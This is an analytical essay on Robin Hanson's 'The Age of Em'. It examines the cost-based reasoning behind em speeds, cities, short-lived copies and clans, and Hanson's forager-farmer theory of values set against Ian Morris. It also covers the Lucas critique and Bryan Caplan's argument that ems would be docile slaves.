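Ems on subsistence wages can afford little beyond their running costs, so these costs shape most of em life. Hanson derives much of the book's detail from a few assumptions about these costs, using physics, economics and guesses about what people enjoy or will put up with. The guesses are easy to miss because they often come between two calculations.

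### Mind speed

A brain's billions of slow cells work at the same time, so an emulation can divide the work among many processors. Making an em think twice as fast takes about twice as many processors and costs about twice as much. In the chapter summaries, Hanson expects this to hold from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of thought, as the em experiences it, therefore costs about the same at any of these speeds, and firms can choose the speed that suits each task.

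This doesn't hold for extremely slow ems, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An em's memories take up the same storage however slowly it runs, so once storage is the main cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth using is one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range that spans a factor of 100 million. An em that had run at the middle estimate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

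Hanson matches speeds to jobs within the range where cost is proportional to speed. In his talk, ems who drive slow trucks run slowly, those who deal with humans run at human speed, and bosses and software engineers run fast. Ems usually run faster during leisure than at work. In Alexander's *Book Review*, for example, an em speeds up a thousandfold for a week's holiday and is back at work ten minutes later. People who talk to each other need similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to clump at a few standard levels, each about eight times faster than the one below.

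His typical speed of 1,000 times human is a compromise. A fast em has to live close to the people it meets, or signal delays become noticeable. A slow em finds that its job has changed before its career is over. The 15-kilometre limit on comfortable meetings is one case of a general rule. If *s* is the speed relative to a human and *c* is the speed of light, the greatest distance is

$$d = \frac{c \times 0.1\ \text{s}}{2s}$$

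| Speed | Greatest meeting distance | Subjective length of a calendar month | Height of a matching body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 month | 1.8 m |
| 16 | 940 km | 16 months | 11 cm |
| 260 | 58 km | 22 years | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 83 years | 2 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 83,000 years | 0.002 mm |

The distances come from physics and are upper limits, because signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum. The proportional cost comes from engineering and economics. How much delay people will tolerate is a guess about their tastes.

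In *Variations*, a chapter near the end of the book, Hanson puts the typical em speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000. That range depends on the economy doubling about once a month. If it doubled every 18 months, as in his own growth model, an em at 67 times human speed would experience a century between doublings. People today also manage forty-year careers while the economy doubles two or three times, and Hanson expects innovation to contribute less to growth among ems. These points affect the figure of 1,000 but not the argument that speeds will clump.

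### Careers and savings

An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about 83 years in one calendar month. An economy that doubles every month therefore doubles about once in a typical em's working life. Hanson concludes that such an em would hardly need to retrain during a century-long career and would find its world more stable than people find theirs today. He expects careers to end after about a century because minds become less flexible with experience. He extrapolates this from human ageing and from old software, which gets harder to adapt, but nobody has observed a mind that has worked for a century.

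If investments grow as fast as the economy, a retired human's holdings double every month and multiply about 4,000-fold in a year. For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, the same investments return only about 0.8% per subjective year. In his 1994 article, Hanson inferred that fast minds would see less point in saving, while slow ones would be much more tempted to save. A year's journey to Mars would also be hard to justify, because the money spent on it could have grown about 4,000-fold if invested at home.

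The returns follow from the assumed growth rate, but the conclusion about saving also requires a guess about how patient ems would be. Hanson limited that conclusion to "a given set of values", and later in the same article he argued that selection would change those values. Lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their investments would end up with most of the wealth, so patient ems might come to dominate even at 0.8% a year.

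Running slowly also makes retirement cheap. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed, so it costs 10 cents a year at a thousandth of that speed. Savings of $10 at 1% interest would pay for this indefinitely. But the retiree would experience only a week every twenty years, and a war or an economic collapse might come within what feels to the retiree like a few minutes.

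### The tiny bodies of 1994

The fast uploads in Hanson's 1994 article ran at about 260 times human speed, in bodies about 7 mm tall that used about 16 watts. He based these figures on what would fit inside a head, assuming that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second at human speed and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. His hardware assumptions came from *Nanosystems*, K. Eric Drexler's 1992 book, which described computers with moving parts the size of molecules.

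Hanson did not show his working, but a reader can reconstruct most of it. Human reaction time roughly matches the quickest movements of the body parts people control. Limbs 260 times shorter can move about 260 times faster, so a mind sped up by that factor suits a body about 7 mm tall (1.8 m divided by 260). Its brain cavity is 260³ times smaller than a human's, or less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. All 10¹⁵ bits have to fit in that space, so each gets a cube about 4 nanometres wide. The brain also has to carry out 2.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions per second, which at 16 watts allows about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each.

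A faster mind needs more computing power in a smaller head, so the computing power required per cubic millimetre rises with the fourth power of speed. Going from 260 to 1,000 times human speed would take hardware about 220 times denser, which is presumably why Hanson stopped near 260. In the book, the same rule makes the body of an em at 1,000 times human speed 2 mm tall. But most ems work in virtual reality and their brains stay in racks, so head size no longer limits their speed.

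The scaling of limbs follows from physics, and the hardware figures come from a theoretical design. Whether anyone would want a human-shaped body with the brain inside it is a matter of taste, and Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might operate bodies remotely instead. He thought uploads with tiny bodies would glow in air like Tinkerbell or have to live underwater to keep cool. He also wrote that billions of them could share one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. At 16 watts each, a billion would produce 16 gigawatts of heat, about the electrical output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

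### Dense, hot cities

In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson (2013) worked out how a city of computers could get rid of its heat. Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat, so he expected processors after about 2035 to save energy by erasing as few bits as possible. The faster such a processor runs, the more bits it erases per operation. Doubling its speed doubles both the operations per second and the heat from each operation, so it produces four times as much heat per second.

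Suppose a firm runs *N* processors at speed *s*, and pays *p* to rent each one. Energy and cooling cost *q* times the square of the speed. The total cost is *pN* + *qNs*², and the amount of computing is *Ns*, so each unit of computing costs

$$\frac{p}{s} + qs$$

This is lowest when *p* = *qs*², which means that the firm spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. (Here *s* is the speed of a processor. To think faster, an em uses more processors, each running at this cheapest speed.)

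Hanson then infers that cooling pipes would take up about half of a city's volume. The algebra is about money, so this inference also assumes that pipes are the main cost of cooling and that space for pipes costs about as much as space for hardware. It is a reasonable first estimate, but much less certain than the conclusion that the budgets are equal.

A city's volume grows faster than the surface through which coolant enters, which could limit its size. Hanson argues that pipes can branch like blood vessels, so each time the city's volume doubles, the share taken up by pipes rises by only a fixed amount. Output per person also rises with city size. The exponent from the Basin of Mexico implies a gain of about 12% per doubling, and these gains compound, so they eventually outgrow the fixed increases in the pipes' share. If that share does rise by a fixed amount each time, it must eventually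 reach 100%, so cities have a maximum size. But at one percentage point per doubling, a city that started at half pipes could still double almost fifty times.

Traffic is one reason human cities stop growing. Ems can meet by sending signals to a shared virtual room, so they avoid most of this congestion. Goods still have to travel, and a nine-minute lorry trip of 15 km lasts more than six days for an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson therefore expects local production and very few cities, with the faster ems mostly near the centre. Pipes bring in ice slurry for cooling and carry out water near boiling point, and the hardware may be just as hot.

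The engineer Keith Henson started from similar physics but imagined a very different city. As Hanson reports in *Henson On Ems*, Henson assumed that people would compete to seem clever, and therefore sexy, by thinking as fast as possible. He assumed they would run at a million times human speed and accept a communication delay of two subjective seconds. The resulting cities were spheres about 300 metres in radius, each with around 30 million ems, sunk in the ocean for cooling. Hanson answered that ems do not reproduce through sex and could not afford to run a million times faster. He also pointed out that the distance over which people can talk without delay has never had much effect on the size of cities or cultures.

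That last point also weakens the case for Hanson's choice of speed. If ems accepted Henson's two-second delay, they could run at 1,000 times human speed and meet across 300 km, or stay within 15 km and run at 20,000 times human speed. The physics is the same in both cases, and the disagreement is only about how long a delay ems would tolerate, which is a matter of taste. The case for dense cities is stronger than the case for the 15 km figure, because slow transport and the productivity of large groups also favor density.

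### Short-lived copies and cheap training

An em who works twelve hours of each subjective day needs hardware for all twenty-four. A spur copied from a rested em can work for its whole short life, so it needs half as much hardware to do the same work, or a third as much as an em who works eight hours a day. This fits Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

But the employer loses whatever the spur learns. In Alexander's example, a surgeon starts each shift as a fresh copy of the same well-rested person. This works if nothing has to carry over from one day to the next, but the surgeon doesn't improve with practice because no copy remembers the operations from earlier shifts.

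Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for twenty years. But a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job each day, and only one went on to the next day. The plumber and his copies spent over 99% of their waking hours at work. Hanson's ems know about this selective memory, but they don't dwell on it.

Hanson uses research on fatigue to estimate that many spurs would last about an hour. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he says that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so people need breaks every hour or two. But by these figures an hour's work needs only six minutes of rest. A spur that worked for four hours with breaks would spend less than a tenth of its time resting, so fatigue gives employers little reason to prefer one-hour spurs to four-hour ones.

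The savings follow from simple economics, but it is doubtful whether spurs would accept their end calmly. Hanson compares it to taking a drug at a party that stops you remembering the evening, which he thinks most people would not regard as dying. He expects competition to select ems who think this way, whether or not they are right. Selection could favour people who agree to make spurs. But the spur has to work well in its last hour, when it has nothing left to gain for itself, and the party comparison does not show that it would.

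Training is cheap for a similar reason. If a course costs $1 million and the graduate makes 10,000 copies, each copy's share is $100. An investor can afford to train many people and copy only the best one. If trainees' later productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of 100 will typically be about 25% better than average. With a standard deviation of 20%, the best will be about 50% better. Hanson therefore expects ems to have varied, risky childhoods and then steady working lives, since employers want trainees to differ but workers to be predictable. This inference depends very little on assumptions about tastes, but it does assume that the qualities that made someone the best trainee will last.

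### Clans, courts and firms

A clan shares one reputation. If one John cheats a customer, other customers become wary of every John, so the Johns have a reason to watch each other. In *Introduction*, Hanson makes clans legally liable for what their members do. He had already suggested in 1994 that courts could hold all copies responsible for any one copy's crimes, using fines where possible so that the copies could insure each other. Lenders could likewise refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted.

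Shared liability gives members a financial reason to cooperate, but Hanson also expects them to trust their clan more than people now trust their families. This is a guess about how copies would feel towards each other, and the opposite is easy to argue. In 1994 he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal while others "might fight constantly". He added that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, so a member of a million-copy family would probably try even harder to be different. In the book, clans avoid direct meetings and competition between members, which suggests that getting along takes them some effort. Competition might favour harmonious clans, but courts and lenders could enforce shared liability even if members didn't get along.

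Spurs also allow new ways to keep secrets. A police spur could search private files, report only crimes and then end. If a president wants support for a war but can't reveal the reasons, a copy of the president and a copy of a doubtful citizen can discuss them inside a sealed computer. The citizen's copy sends out only a yes or no, and both copies end. The citizen learns what someone with the same judgement concluded from the evidence. But that copy can't check anything outside the computer, so good forgeries would persuade it as well as real evidence.

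Hanson's proposal to weight votes by speed follows from the cost of running ems. With one vote per em, a clan could replace one fast member with a thousand slow ones for the same money and gain 999 votes. Weighting by speed removes this advantage, because a clan's votes then rise with the amount of hardware it runs. It also lets clans buy votes by paying for more hardware. Ten billion humans would have as many votes as ten million ems running at 1,000 times human speed, so retired humans could not rely on elections to protect their property.

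Hanson combines several of these results to describe firms. A fast boss can supervise more people, and a manager can speed up whichever team is behind, so large projects finish on time, though they may go over budget. Clans buy shares in the firms where their members work, which gives members a reason to be useful rather than just score well in evaluations. Hanson infers that firms would be larger and better run. But he also expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family favouritism is today, and shifting alliances of clans to make company politics wasteful. It is reasonable to infer that firms would be larger, but whether they would be better run depends on whether the management gains outweigh these problems, and nobody has measured either.

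### How to audit a detail

Caplan tested the book on five pages chosen at random, but a reader can check any single detail in three steps:

1. Write out the chain from the premise to the conclusion, with every assumption on its own line, and label each one as physics, economics or taste.
2. Mark the weakest link, and work out how much the conclusion changes if that link is wrong.
3. Try to argue for the opposite conclusion from the same premises. If this is just as easy, treat the matter as open.

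Hanson's prediction of local production holds up well. It assumes that ems run fast, that goods move no faster than they do now, and that ems want to avoid waiting. The assumption about typical speed is the weakest. But even at 67 times human speed, the nine-minute delivery takes ten subjective hours, and it is hard to see why faster minds would want goods from further away.

Hanson's prediction about swearing is weak because it conflicts with his other claims about ems. He argues that low wages would push work groups to their limits, and that ems would therefore swear, insult and tease each other as people in high-stress jobs do. But he also describes ems as unusually religious, agreeable and conscientious, and says that poverty makes them more like farmers, who cared more about politeness and self-control than foragers did. Those premises suggest that ems would swear less than people today.

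Long chains of inference need particular care. If four independent links are each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to his interviewer at the Los Angeles Review of Books.

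## Predicting values from foragers, farmers and industry

Hanson's claim that poor ems would care about politeness, as farmers did, comes from a broader theory of how values change. He uses this theory where he can infer little from costs, for example to predict what ems would think about rank, marriage and religion.

### From foragers to farmers and partway back

Foragers lived in small bands that moved often. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in extracts posted as *Farmers, Foragers, Fossils* (2021), explains why sharing suited them. A hunter who made a big kill could not store the meat, so he lost little by giving it away and might get a share of someone else's kill later. Foragers had little property to pass on, so they cared less than farmers about who a child's father was, and an abused wife could usually just leave. Hanson thinks such attitudes come most naturally to humans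 because our ancestors lived this way for so long.

Farming required different behaviour, because crops need work on a fixed timetable and a family has to hold on to its land. The Politic's *Less is More*, an article on Hanson's ideas, describes the farmers in his theory as working longer, accepting hierarchy, enforcing norms strictly and believing firmly in good and evil. Hanson argues that it took strong cultural pressure to make foragers live like this.

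Industry then made people rich, and rich people feel the pressure less. In a 2010 post quoted in *Liberals versus conservatives*, Hanson wrote that people live like farmers when poor but "prefer to buy a forager lifestyle when rich". He made an exception for schools and workplaces, which still rank people and give them orders, because he thinks an industrial economy could not produce its wealth without ranking and orders.

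Ems would be poor again, so Hanson expects them to move back towards farmer values. The book's chapter summaries contain these predictions:

- **Work:** Ems tend to be workaholics.
- **Equality:** Cities, firms and families are more unequal than today, although wages are more equal. Differences in speed create a class system, and ems flatter their bosses more and criticize them less.
- **Sex and marriage:** Ems tend to be married. They do not need sex to reproduce, so some may suppress the desire for it, but Hanson expects most to go on wanting sex and lasting partners.
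- **Religion:** Ems are more religious than people in rich countries today.
- **Leisure:** Ems have little free time and spend it in beautiful virtual worlds. They show off less than people do now, partly because they are poorer.

### Poverty, pressure and selection

The summaries also attribute ems' marriages and religion to ems being unusually productive, which has nothing to do with farming. Three mechanisms could make ems differ from people today, and Hanson's conclusions are easier to check if we consider each mechanism separately.

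Suppose most ems pray. They might pray because it comforts them in a hard life on low wages (adaptation to poverty). Their clans might expect it and disapprove of anyone who stops (cultural pressure). Or employers might have copied religious people more often because they were better workers (selection). If wages then rose tenfold, ems who prayed for comfort might soon stop. A habit that depended on clan approval would fade slowly, as higher wages made disapproval easier to bear. Ems copied from religious people would probably keep praying.

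| Prediction | Mechanism it mainly needs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours, little leisure | Poverty, with help from selection | Tired ems may produce less |
| Respect for rank | Cultural pressure | The first ems grew up in fairly egalitarian societies |
| Religion and marriage | Selection | Religious or married people may be productive today for reasons that do not apply to ems |
| Few children | Selection and cost | Farmers had many children, so they are no guide |
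| Calm about a copy's end | Selection | No earlier society offers a precedent |

Poverty alone can't produce farmer values, because foragers owned less than farmers and still refused to defer to anyone. To predict farmer values from low wages, Hanson also has to assume that ems would face roughly the same demands as farmers did. This is plausible for hard, routine work in crowded places, but much less so for the conditions behind farmers' views on sex and inheritance.

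Cultural pressure also takes time. Farmers had thousands of years to develop their customs and taught them to children. Ems have one or two thousand subjective years at the typical speed, and most begin as copies of adults. A prediction that depends on ems acquiring new convictions is therefore less secure than one that depends only on employers choosing among existing people.

### Selection among copied minds

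Hanson made the argument from selection in 1994. If children inherit values from their parents, after enough generations most people should hold whatever values lead to the most descendants. This process is slow among humans, and industrial growth has lasted only about a dozen generations. Copying minds removes this delay and transmits values almost perfectly, whereas a human child may pick up quite different ideas from friends or teachers.

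A standard formula from population genetics shows how much the speed matters. If one type of em leaves a fraction *s* more copies per generation than the others, its share of the population *p* changes over *n* generations as follows:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = (1+s)^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A type that starts as one in a million and has a 10% advantage per generation needs about 145 generations to become half the population. With human generations of 25 years, that takes about 3,600 years. Ems could do it within a two-year em era if they made a new generation every five days. Lenders could speed this up by looking for the right candidates. If they doubled the type's numbers relative to the others every generation, it would need only 20 generations.

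Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that save and invest well, because wealthier lineages can afford more copies. Ems who copied themselves for company would become numerous for a while and then run short of money.

The same reasoning applies to death. Suppose a copy can stake everything it has on a project that fails 70% of the time and otherwise returns five times the stake. An em who took this bet ten times would have about six chances in a million of surviving. But a lineage that sent 1,000 copies, each to a separate project, would get back about 1,500 stakes, even though about 700 copies would be ruined and evicted from their hardware. Selection therefore favours copies who can accept such an end, but not recklessness by the whole lineage, because one shared disaster could wipe out everything it had gained. Hanson inferred that successful ems would value short-term returns roughly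 logarithmically, so halving their wealth would be as bad as doubling it would be good.

He thought the desire for children would be the hardest to remove. Children would be a poor investment when a trained adult could be copied immediately, but people deeply want them, including the people whose brains become the first ems.

Copying does not create new values, so selection can only draw on values that someone already has, though it can quickly pick out even the rare person who enjoys a twelve-hour day. Hanson expected that once a few extreme lineages had taken over, further change would depend on how much people's values drift with age or adjust to harsh conditions. He also mentioned cruder ways to change values, such as drugs or even torture, which experimenters could test repeatedly on copies that started out identical. He did not advocate these methods, and he suspected that human values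 were varied enough to make them unnecessary.

### Morris's energy theory

Morris found a similar pattern in history but explained it differently. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that the way a society captures energy determines which forms of organization succeed, and that each form rewards particular values. More energy supports larger and denser populations, which have to organize in new ways. Societies whose values suit the new form of organization then outcompete the rest.

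The table combines his figures with his ratings of what each kind of society tolerates, based on a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | About 5,000 kcal | Up to about 30,000 kcal | Over 230,000 kcal (West, 1970s) |
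| Tolerance of political inequality | Low | High | Low |
| Tolerance of wealth inequality | Low | High | Medium |
| Tolerance of gender inequality | Medium | High | Low |
| Tolerance of violence | Medium | Low to medium | Low |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 on average | 0.48 on average | 0.25 to 0.35 seems most sustainable |

Morris gives practical reasons for most of the farmers' ratings. Peasants needed to inherit houses, fields and flocks to survive, so men guarded the chastity of wives and daughters to be sure who their heirs were. Neither families nor markets could supply enough labour for harbours, roads and temples, so rulers forced people to build them. Most people accepted what he calls the "Old Deal", the idea that the gods made rulers rich because they loved them, so a ruler's wealth was proof of that love.

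Hanson thinks modern societies can be equal because they are rich. Morris thinks equality is useful because industrial economies grow faster when anyone can take any job and ordinary workers can buy what factories make. The two explanations fit much of the same history but lead to different forecasts for ems. Ems have no farms to inherit, do little work that needs muscle and raise few children, so Morris's reasons for patriarchy don't apply to them. They also have more willing workers than any earlier society, which removes his main reason for forced labour. On his account, ems could be very poor and still treat the sexes equally.

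Morris's measure of energy is harder to apply. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or some 400 kcal a day, and Hanson expects em hardware to need much less than a brain at the same speed. The brain of an em running at human speed would therefore use far less energy than a forager captured. At 1,000 times human speed, it might use up to 400,000 kcal per calendar day, more than the total for a person in an industrial society. Because the same em could run at either speed, energy per head gives no clear answer, and a forecaster would have to work from Morris's practical reasons for each value.

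### Objections and Morris's replies

Morris's book includes four responses to his argument. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens was too important to count as an exception among farming societies. He also accused Morris of assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, an idea that suits today's ruling class, according to Pitetti's review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2017). The historian Jonathan Spence found Morris's picture of these societies bland, with little sense of what it was like to live in them.

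Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies, and that how much to simplify depends on the question. This is a fair reply to Spence, since a theory of averages does not have to describe experience. It works less well against Seaford, because Morris himself put Athens and Venice in a separate group of rich trading cities in a 2016 lecture at the London School of Economics, *Each age gets the inequality it needs*. Em cities would live by trade and skilled work, so they might resemble that group more than a typical farming society. But Athens is also problematic as evidence for equality, because only free men could vote and as many as one person in three was a slave.

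The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values a society holds from the values it ought to hold. She suggested that farming let some people amass property and power, and that these people spread ideologies that distorted everyone's moral views. In her account, science and literacy have since begun to correct this. Morris could not believe that a small elite had fooled nearly everyone for ten thousand years. He thought farmers accepted hierarchy because they had learned from experience that it worked.

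If hierarchy spread because it was useful, its future among ems depends on whether it would make their firms and cities more productive. If it spread because powerful people imposed it, we would need to know who owns the hardware that ems run on. The similarity of farming societies on different continents fits both views, since stored grain and inherited land would have given a few people power everywhere.

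The novelist Margaret Atwood asked where horse-riding herders belong in the scheme, since they may have been the first people to wage large-scale war. Herders are a gap in the scheme because they lived off domesticated animals but did not settle down like peasants. Atwood also considered what would happen to values if civilization collapsed.

Pitetti also objects to one of Morris's examples. As a graduate student, Morris went to Kenya determined not to employ underpaid servants, then found that he couldn't manage without local women to fetch water and cook. He took this as evidence that farming societies impose farming values. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had only moved closer to the inequality he already depended on. Similarly, a forecaster who looks only at retired humans might call the em era egalitarian and leisured, even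 though the ems who support them work twelve hours a day.

### Wealth and values across countries

We can test Hanson's version against the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about a hundred countries about their beliefs since 1981. He wrote in 2010 that farmers differ from foragers in much the same way that poor countries differ from rich ones in the survey, and this is largely right. People in poorer countries tend to put more weight on religion, obedience and family duty, while people in richer ones tend to put more on tolerance, personal choice and equality between the sexes.

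But political scientists usually need two scales to summarize the answers, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Several former communist countries are quite secular but still concerned with survival, while some Latin American countries are religious and score fairly high on self-expression. A single move from farmer to forager values cannot describe both groups.

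Some rich countries are traditional. Americans are richer than most western Europeans and noticeably more religious. Qatar and Kuwait became very rich from oil and remain much more traditional than European countries with similar incomes. Hanson could answer that Qatar and Kuwait have been rich for only a couple of generations. Morris's theory explains these two countries more easily, because a state funded by oil revenue has less need for the open labour markets that reward equality in other rich countries.

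These comparisons involve people who grew up in different societies, whereas the first ems would be adults from rich countries who suddenly became poor. The collapse of the Soviet economy is a closer parallel. Surveys found that Russians moved towards survival values as incomes fell in the 1990s. This supports Hanson, though Russians lost their political system at the same time, and their values did not become those of traditional farmers.

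### Cases that do not fit

The Kwakiutl of British Columbia lived by foraging, mostly in places with so much fish that they could settle and store food. They had nobles and slaves. If wealth made people more egalitarian, they should have been more equal than poorer foragers. Their inequality is better explained by the fact that a few families could control the stored food than by wealth.

Rich people in farming societies also complicate these predictions. The Politic notes that, in Hanson's view, past elites were rich enough to return to forager ways. Wealthy Romans had leisure, but they also kept slaves and cared intensely about rank. One of them, Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, left enough cash to feed 500,000 people for a year. Wealth may lead people to choose more free time without making them want equality, so one prediction could fail among ems while the other holds.

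Readers discussing Morris in *Review Foragers Farmers and Fossil Fuels* raised other difficulties. Societies that farmed with hoes had less unequal gender roles than societies that used ploughs, which require more upper-body strength. This fits Morris's general approach, but it means that "farmer values" varied considerably. One reader also pointed out that slaves in medieval Europe gradually became serfs and gained customary rights long before factories existed.

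Marriage varies just as much. Discover's *Farmers Foragers and Us* mentions the common claim that most societies consider it ideal for a man to have several wives, even though most men in them don't. Only a minority of people now hold that ideal. A forecaster who predicts "farmer" marriage for ems therefore has to choose whether to count societies or people.

Violence is the clearest exception to Hanson's idea that rich people return to forager ways. As Ranalli (2016) notes in *Fueling Value Change*, Morris finds that tolerance of violence between individuals fell with farming and fell again with industry. If rich people were simply returning to forager attitudes, they should have become more tolerant of such violence.

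### Cultural drift

In *Staying Like Foragers* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson still says that modern values are mainly a return to forager ways, but he now puts more weight on weak selection between cultures. When few cultures fail because of harmful values, values can drift, and human biology pulls them towards what foragers found natural.

To test the idea, he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and classify them. Of the changes that fitted one of the two types, the share that moved towards forager styles was 37% for 1400 to 1726, 59% and 65% for the next two centuries, and 89% for the last hundred years. The timing fits the theory, since most people in the West became rich only in the last period. But the models chose the examples as well as classifying them, and they were probably trained on many accounts of history as progress towards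 equality. The 59% figure is also weak evidence, because with 100 independent changes it would be within two standard errors of an even split.

Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration* explains how Hanson thinks cultural drift became a problem. Until a few centuries ago, there were many cultures, which changed slowly, and the less successful ones tended to disappear. Capitalism then put strong pressure on work and technology, while people used their new wealth to keep love, friendship, parenting and government free from it. He believes these parts of life are becoming maladaptive, and his George Mason University page describes cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. He expects pressure to return eventually, perhaps as cultures like those of the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) replace the present one.

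This changes the forecast for ems. In the earlier account, they move back towards farmer values because they are poor. In the later one, strong selection among workers on subsistence wages makes their culture adaptive again, probably because large firms gain control over more of life outside work. Those adaptive values need not resemble farmers' values. For example, an em firm might arrange its workers' friendships and marriages but not need religion.

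A commenter objected that "adaptive" has no clear meaning for cultures, which have no genes or generations and often spread by persuasion. If survival is the test, modern culture was more adaptive than the older ones it replaced. The objection is weaker for ems because they have clear ancestors and anyone could count their copies.

Hanson also expects most ems to live in a few large cities, which creates another difficulty. Selection could still act quickly on differences between clans, but customs shared by a whole city would be competing with very few others. If weak competition between cultures lets values drift today, it could do the same among ems, even while individual workers compete fiercely for jobs.

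## Testing whether human behaviour is a guide to digital minds

Hanson's evidence about work, loyalty and religion comes from people whom no employer could copy, edit, pause or delete. Economists have long known that much smaller changes can make a measured relation useless. *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, criticized the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. The models recorded how people had responded to past conditions. But people respond partly to what they expect, and a new policy changes their responses by changing their expectations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

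### A tax credit for machines

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, the credit pays 10% of the price, capital costs 14% a year, and machines lose 15% of their value each year. The last two rates come from a study Lucas discussed, and the other figures are illustrative. Without a credit, a firm that buys a machine and sells it a year later pays $114, including the cost of capital, and gets $85 back, so a year's use costs $29.

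With a permanent credit, a new machine always costs $90 and a year-old one sells for $76.50, so a year's use costs $26.10. If the credit is available this year only, a firm still pays $90. But next year's buyers will pay full price, so the firm can sell its used machine for $85, and the year's use costs only $17.60. A temporary credit therefore gives firms a much stronger reason to buy now.

Let *Ψ* be the credit, *r* the cost of capital and *δ* the rate at which machines lose value. Let *p* be the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and *q* the chance that a missing one appears. Switching the credit on then lowers the yearly cost, as a share of the machine's price, by

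$$\Psi\,[\,1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)\,]$$

In the study, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson treated the credit as permanent (*p* = 1, *q* = 0), which gives a reduction of 2.9%. If the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.2), the reduction is 13.1%, about 4.5 times as large. Lucas thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because firms take time to adjust. Still, an equation that fitted past data well could give an estimate of the policy's effect that was several times too large or too small.

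### Changing the people as well as the rules

Lucas wrote measured behaviour *θ* as a function *θ*(*λ*) of the rules *λ*. To forecast behaviour under new rules, an economist has to work out what people would choose, which is possible if their tastes and technology stay fairly stable. With tastes *u* and technology *k* written in, the function is

$$\theta = \theta(\lambda, u, k)$$

A tax reform changes *λ*, whereas cheap ems change *k*, and anyone who can select and edit minds can also choose *u*. The regime-change objection to extrapolating from social science is therefore that a relation measured among humans is evidence about digital minds only if whatever produced it is still present.

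Human estimates of how much more people work when pay rises would be far too low for ems, even ems with exactly the same tastes as the people studied. A human can add only the hours left in the week, but an em can also make copies of herself. Being able to pause would also change how ems look for work. An unemployed human has to eat and may soon accept a worse job, while a paused em costs only storage and can wait.

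The ability to copy and delete minds changes bargaining. In the ultimatum game, students often reject offers below 20%, and the proposer has to guess the lowest offer the other player will accept. A proposer with a saved copy of that player could test offers of 1%, then 2%, then 3%, deleting each copy that refused, and make the real offer at the lowest level a copy accepted. An em could protect herself only by controlling who runs her copies. Someone who could edit her could remove her tendency to refuse.

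This objection affects some of Hanson's conclusions much more than others. He derives falling wages from the choices of a lawyer who can be copied, which is roughly the kind of reasoning Lucas recommended. But his estimates of fatigue and his link between religion and productivity come directly from measurements of humans. Writing at Econlib, Caplan similarly accused Hanson of applying standard growth theory mechanically to a situation "the model was never designed to handle".

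### Caplan's argument from selection

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that Hanson's biggest mistake concerns ems' tastes. He points out that Hanson argues from what humans typically do, yet says that ems descend from a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint and have little personal life.

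Caplan (2016) later set out the argument in five steps:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first control which brains get copied and what situation the copies wake up in, so slavery would be an option.
3. Apart from morality and law, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much they can do.
4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same from all the others.
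5. Human control would last, because kinder treatment would cost more as the em economy grew, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Hanson had reported him as saying this of all ems, which Caplan called an overstatement. In another post, Caplan (2016) explained why owners would want docile slaves. Slave owners once sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them obedient, but torturing and frightening people takes resources. Owners of ems could save those resources by copying someone who was already obedient.

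One of Hanson's replies, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the earliest scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either volunteer because they expected decent treatment as ems or have to be killed against their will. This is a good argument about the first ems, but it does not guarantee that later owners would treat their copies well.

Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* before Caplan listed his five steps. Owners used pain and close control mainly for work such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. In complex jobs they usually allowed slaves more discretion and often let them keep some of what they earned. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks debt would motivate ems about as well as slavery. He also found that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive.

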